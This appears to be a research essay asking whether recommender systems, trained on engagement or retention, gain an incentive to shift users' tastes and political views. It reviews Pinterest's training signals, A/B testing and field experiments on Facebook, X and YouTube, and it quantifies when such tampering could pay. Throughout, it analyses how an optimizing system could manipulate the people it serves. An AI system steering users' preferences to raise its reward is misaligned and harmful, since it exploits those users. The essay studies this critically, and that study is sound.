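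They estimated the links from production traffic. After opening and saving a Pin on the home feed, users viewed an average of 7.8 more pages in that session, compared with 4.45 for users who had only reached the home feed. Users whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes came back a median of 2.7 hours sooner than users with shorter sessions.

Training on a signal chosen because it predicts retention can create part of the incentive to change users. Suppose seeing a Pin about home renovation makes a user more inclined to save renovation Pins for the rest of the evening. The ranker's training labels credit the first Pin with those later saves, so they reward changing her as well as matching her existing taste. If the same Pin made her save more next month, the labels wouldn't count those saves, because they cover activity only until the end of the day.

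The labels also reward Pins that did not change the user. Someone planning a renovation opens renovation Pins, stays longer and saves more whatever Pinterest does, and the labels credit the Pins she opened first. The direction of a correlation can also depend on how Pinterest measures it. Clicks on Pins predicted a lasting rise in activity when the researchers ranked each day against the user's own history, but they predicted a lower chance of such a rise when the researchers adjusted for how many Pins the user had seen.

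Pinterest's reward for new interests comes closest to directly rewarding a change in taste. According to an answer in a LessWrong discussion, *What's the actual evidence that AI marketing tools are ...*, better results from finely targeted advertising don't show that a system has changed anyone, but converting people from unrelated segments would. That test fits Pinterest's case, but a first saved Pin about woodworking may only reveal an interest that Pinterest hadn't recorded.

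This reward also pushes users in the opposite direction from the one Russell describes. He expects engagement to favour users who are more predictable, whereas Pinterest's researchers believe that users with broader interests stay longer. They cite earlier work arguing that feedback loops from short-term signals make feeds more uniform and reduce return visits. If they are right, optimizing over a longer horizon would reduce the pressure to narrow people's tastes, at least on a site where people look for ideas, though a political news feed could be different.

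### Live tests that keep the winner

A company can select for far-sighted results even if its recommender isn't far-sighted, because its engineers run an outer optimization loop when they test versions of a feed on users and keep the winner.

Cunningham writes that platforms rank by engagement only because it increases retention. In experiments, users of engagement-ranked feeds consistently show "substantially higher" long-run retention and time spent than users of unranked feeds. So the objective of most feeds, even those whose ranker predicts one click at a time, seems to have been chosen for its long-run results. The experiments don't show whether people stayed because the ranked feed was better or because it had changed them.

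Live tests avoid several of the obstacles to learning in training. Random assignment removes the confounding in logs, and a month-long test measures a month of behaviour. It also measures the effect of the whole policy, so nobody has to work out which recommendation changed the user. Pinterest's tests detected gains of around 0.1% within weeks. If one version happened to make people slightly more habitual users, it could win a test even though no ranker had learned to do this and no engineer had intended it.

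The selection is slow, though. A company that runs month-long tests one after another gets about a dozen rounds a year, and engineers propose the versions, so few are likely to contain an elaborate steering strategy by accident. Companies can speed this up by running tests in parallel and using software to search for the best weights in the ranking score. Pinterest's new data system also cut the time needed to turn an idea for a training signal into an experiment from about three weeks to two days.

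Team goals can shorten the horizon again. Cunningham notes that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, so they may choose the version with the most clicks this month. Pinterest's rule of keeping immediate engagement steady also happens to guard against some tampering. A version that lost clicks now to gain more later, as tampering by provocation does, would probably fail that test, but one that changed people through content they already click on would pass.

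Retraining also creates a feedback loop, but not the same incentive to change the user. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* argues that knowledge of RL can help engineers diagnose the long-term effects of any machine-learning product that people use. Facebook researchers modelled one such effect in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that people drift slightly towards recommendations that match their opinions and away from others, and asks when their preferences settle at a fixed point. A ranker retrained on such users may amplify the drift even though its reward doesn't include it.

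Data on how users behave over time can't distinguish drift in their preferences from an incentive to change them either. In *Ensuring Ethical AI*, Rystrøm studied more than 50,000 Amazon customers with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how hard it is for someone to change the preferences that a recommender responds to. The barrier rose over time, but he warns that the measure introduces sampling bias. Even without that bias, the result would show that leaving a category had become harder, but not that Amazon's training rewarded this.

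### Longer horizons as a remedy

*Better Feeds* (2025), from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, rejects the idea that users must choose between today's default feeds and chronological ones, and recommends optimizing for long-term user value. This is compatible with Kasirzadeh and Evans's warning if "value" means something other than clicks or return visits. If a platform measures long-term value by how often people come back, it combines long-term optimization with a reward for engagement, which is what Kasirzadeh and Evans warn about.

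The reformers have good reason to dislike short horizons. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide rationally whether to start an item but impulsively how long to stay with it. Suppose a user watches a tempting video for 20 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 10. An algorithm that maximizes viewing time will keep offering her the tempting video unless she refuses it more than half the time, and each time she refuses, she misses the enjoyment it would have given her.

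Shirali proves that the strategy is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shorter-sighted users end up serving the algorithm's objective. Giving users a signal that takes a little effort to send, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look.

Users' interests stay fixed within each session in this model, so none of the harm comes from tampering.

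### Creators who adapt

A myopic recommender can also pass on steering that others have planned. Stray and colleagues point out that content creators have an incentive to produce whatever reinforces the feedback loops that bring them attention, which changes what the recommender has to choose from. They add that the algorithm controls only one of the three links in the loop, how people's engagement affects what they see. The other two, how people respond to what they see and how their views affect what they engage with next, depend on psychology and society.

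Creators are better placed than most recommenders to plan ahead. A video maker whose income depends on subscribers can gain for years from turning a casual viewer into a fan, and she can work out how to do it without learning from logs. She might end each video with an unresolved question or persuade viewers that other sources are lying to them. The ranker then promotes her videos because people click on them.

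Some of this can happen without planning. Shah suggests that many people like to state their opinions loudly and the persuasive ones rise to the top, rather than that people are deliberately building tools for persuasion. A ranker that rewards engagement could do that sorting.

Most creators have little reason to make people more predictable in general, though. Suppose a video makes a viewer more partisan, and she then watches ten extra partisan videos a week, spread evenly over 50 channels. Over five weeks, the channel that changed her gets one extra view and the platform gets 50. Creators benefit more from loyalty to their own channel, which the Kuaishou system also favours by rewarding follows and gifts to a particular author.

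Ordinary live tests would miss most of this adaptation. When a platform tries a new ranking on 1.5% of its users, creators barely notice and keep making the same videos, which both the test and control groups then see. Creators change what they make after the launch, when no control group remains. To measure that change, a platform would have to change the ranking for every user in some countries and not in others, then compare what creators produce and how their audiences change in the two sets of countries over the following months.

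## Experiments on how far recommendations change real users

A recommender gains from tampering only if its recommendations change people and they then engage more, for long enough to make up for any clicks it gave up. Experiments on real users mostly test whether a feed changes attitudes. They rarely measure how long a change lasts or whether it leads to more clicks.

### Opposing posts and hardened views

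In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, opposing posts make partisans keener on their own side. They took this rule from research led by the sociologist Christopher Bail. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the main experiment. The researchers asked 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who regularly used Twitter whether they agreed with ten policy statements. A week later they offered a random group $11 each to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofits on the other side of politics. The researchers didn't tell participants this in advance.

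After the month, Republicans assigned to the liberal account were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans in the control group, or about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Democrats assigned to the conservative account were 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every weekly question about the account's tweets. Only 53 people did so, and the estimate is larger mostly because of how it is calculated. The method roughly divides the effect on everyone assigned to the account by the share who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance produces a larger estimate. It also assumes that the account had no effect on people who answered only some of the questions, which is hard to believe.

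The experiment supports the simulated rule only in part. The rule hardens left-wing and right-wing users equally, but in the experiment only Republicans' views clearly shifted. The researchers measured opinions about policy, whereas a recommender would need to make people more likely to click on posts from their own side. They also couldn't rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more political content of any kind.

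Later evidence on opposing posts is mixed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that large field experiments meant to reduce polarization, for example by showing people more from the other party, have found both decreases and increases. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that, in related research on correcting false beliefs, two studies failed to reproduce earlier findings that corrections backfire. Opposing posts probably harden some people's views in some settings, which is much less than the simulation assumes.

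### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

Many critics instead blame feeds full of posts that users already agree with. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which came from a joint project between academics and Meta. The median American user got 50.4% of the content she saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics.

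The experiment ran for three months around the 2020 election with 23,377 users. Facebook moved all like-minded sources down the feed for the treatment group, so these sources made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility towards the other party. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

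This fits half of Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, since posts from a user's own side don't change anyone's views in their simulation. The rule also implies that extra posts from the other side should harden people's views. The treatment group saw more of those posts and its views didn't harden, but the increase was modest and politics made up only about 7% of a typical user's feed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a feed that concentrates on politics.

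The treatment group engaged less with like-minded sources in total, but was more likely to engage with each like-minded post it still saw. The rate may have risen because the posts remaining near the top were the ones people cared about most. This is at least as likely as scarcity having strengthened people's tastes, so a platform that looked only at the rate could be misled.

### Switching an algorithm off, and switching it on

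In the same Meta project, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change affected how much political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of its earlier effects. If the algorithm shows someone new accounts and she follows them, she will keep seeing their posts after she switches to a chronological feed. They tested this on X in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching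 in either direction.

Switching the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

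The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Among participants who had the algorithm switched on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the control group. Even if the newly exposed users returned to a chronological feed, it would contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed didn't change whom they followed when it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm has a lasting effect is plausible, but they never switched the newly exposed users back, so they infer it partly from different people.

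This experiment on X is the clearest evidence here that a commercial feed can change what its users think. It provides little evidence about whether recommenders have an incentive to do so, because X's published ranking code from that year doesn't plan ahead. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so people may have engaged more because its posts were more appealing. The experiment can't separate that effect from any extra engagement by people whose views had changed.

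The effect might also be smaller for most users, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The shift also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

### Sequences of videos

Tampering depends on the order of recommendations, which the Facebook and X experiments didn't control. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on an imitation of YouTube that used real videos and real recommendations.

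In three of the experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five. One version of the recommender offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side. The other version offered two from each side. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the idea of a rabbit hole by assigning people to a fixed sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level.

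The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects of long-term exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also describe an earlier experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

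In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for an average of 23 minutes. That is far too short to test slow radicalization, but it is relevant to published RL systems with short horizons, such as YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, whose horizon is 4 to 10 hours. If one sitting of slanted videos barely changes people's opinions, such a system can gain little reward from changing them before its horizon ends. It could still gain reward from changing people's mood or curiosity, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

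### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. They listed eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and a language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of them. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered each feed as it loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

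The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds of the treatment groups for seven days. One group saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw about 23% more. The extra posts matched the participants' political attitudes.

The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

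The two treatments differed greatly in size. Before the experiment, participants saw about 17 hostile posts a day on average (10.6% of 158). At that rate, one group lost roughly 107 hostile posts over the week and the other gained about 27, yet attitudes moved by similar amounts. Adding hostile posts may matter more than removing them, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

This experiment also measured engagement while the feeds differed. Participants shown more hostile posts liked 5.46% of posts and reposted 1.07%, compared with 4.48% and 0.52% in the control group. These differences are not statistically significant, nor are those in visits or time spent on X. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. A larger study might find a difference, though Piccardi and colleagues expect it to be small.

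The evidence on how long the effects last is even weaker. In surveys that appeared inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions, and the researchers infer that the effect was short-lived. But that survey measured the emotions people associated with social media over the previous week, on a coarser scale, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. No later survey measured whether the change in warmth lasted.

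The final version of the paper is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain thinks the effect shouldn't be overgeneralized, because the experiment took place during a heated election season among people whose feeds already contained a lot of political content.

### Tastes and clicking habits

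Political attitudes are probably among the harder things to change. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran laboratory experiments with television programmes and jokes. Participants saw the system's supposed prediction of their rating, which the researchers had raised or lowered, and then rated the item. Their ratings moved towards the one they had been shown.

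Viewers may have enjoyed the programme more, or they may only have adjusted the score they reported. Either way, a recommender that trains on such ratings learns partly from its own predictions, which is a small case of auto-induced distributional shift. The experiments tested whether a recommendation can change a stated preference, but not whether people would then choose more of anything.

Google has measured how earlier exposure changes later clicks, though for advertisements rather than recommendations. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) showed different ads to random groups of search users, then gave all the groups the same treatment and compared how often they clicked. Since the pages no longer differed, any remaining gap had to come from what people had learned earlier. People became more inclined to click on ads after seeing relevant ones that led to good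 pages, and less inclined after seeing poor ones. Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

Tampering requires this kind of effect, a change in users that outlasts the treatment and affects the company's later reward. Here, Google benefited from treating people better. If political feeds work the same way, provoking someone with posts she dislikes would reduce her clicks later as well as at the time. But learning that ads are worth a click is different from becoming more partisan, and is closer to the trust that clickbait destroys. None of the political experiments described above included a final period in which both groups used the same feed while the researchers measured their clicks.

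### Measured effects against the effect that tampering needs

The table shows how little the experiments reveal about whether changed people engage more.

| Experiment | People | Treatment | Change in attitudes | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 1,652 at the start | 1 month | Republicans 0.11 standard deviations more conservative, Democrats no clear change | Not reported |
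| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected | Less with like-minded sources in total, more per post seen |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | One session | No substantial change | Videos chosen and viewing time changed |
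| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees out of 100 | No significant change |

In the worked example, an opposing post had to raise a strong partisan's click rate on own-side posts by about 2.6% for tampering to be worthwhile within 30 posts. Bail's participants could have seen up to 720 opposing messages. If each had raised own-side clicks by 2.6%, a single day's messages would have raised them by 85%. At the simulation's average effect of 5.5%, twelve messages would have taken a strong partisan's click rate from 0.40 to the cap of 0.75. A month of real messages moved Republicans' opinions by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so effects that large on their clicks seem unlikely.

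No formula converts opinions into clicks, so the next table shows what follows if the 720 messages together raised own-side clicks by 10%, 50% or 100%, with each message having the same proportional effect. It uses the click rates from the worked example. The figures in days are based on 50 political posts a day, roughly what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw.

| Assumed rise in own-side clicks after 720 messages | Rise per message | Horizon needed if the change is permanent | Shortest half-life that could ever pay |
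|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.013% | 113 days | 79 days |
| 50% | 0.056% | 27 days | 18 days |
| 100% | 0.096% | 16 days | 11 days |

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the change to fade, and the last column assumes that training counts all later rewards in full. Even if a month of opposing messages doubled own-side clicks, a recommender that counted only the next ten hours of rewards would get less total reward by showing one. For the messages to increase total reward, the change would also have to last for weeks, and the political-feed experiments above didn't follow people for that long after the treatment ended.

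These numbers could understate how feasible tampering is, because participants surely missed many of the account's messages. If they saw one in ten, each message seen had about ten times the estimated effect, and the horizons fall to between 2 and 11 days. Those are still longer than YouTube's 4 to 10 hours, but a system that credits rewards over many visits might reach them.

Trying to change someone with opposing posts also loses clicks, because partisans rarely click on them. Hostile posts from a user's own side get similar engagement to moderate political posts, so a recommender would seem to lose no clicks by showing them. Even a tiny rise in later engagement would then make them worth showing. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant rise, so the incentive to show them depends on an effect too small for their experiment to detect.

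### Averages, fixed treatments and learned sequences

A platform can detect smaller effects than academics can. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube study, notes that academic experiments face practical limits on the effect sizes they can detect. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so it could easily run an experiment of that size. A null result in a sample of a few thousand therefore doesn't show that a platform has nothing to gain from changing its users.

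Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved 5% of its users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average shift would be 0.05 standard deviations, well within the range the Facebook experiment couldn't rule out. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect didn't differ significantly by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy or earlier exposure, but susceptible people needn't share any of those traits. A recommender that learns from each user's clicks could still find those people and steer only them.

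The treatments were also simple rules applied to everyone in a group, such as moving all like-minded sources down the feed. A tampering policy would choose each post for a particular user and adjust to her responses, as the simulated recommenders did, so it could have larger effects than any of these experiments measured. How much larger is unclear, because a learner can only exploit effects it can find in its data.

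None of the experiments showed an RL recommender acting on an incentive to change its users. They compared one feed with another, and a feed can make people more conservative or more hostile regardless of the reward its designers used to train it.
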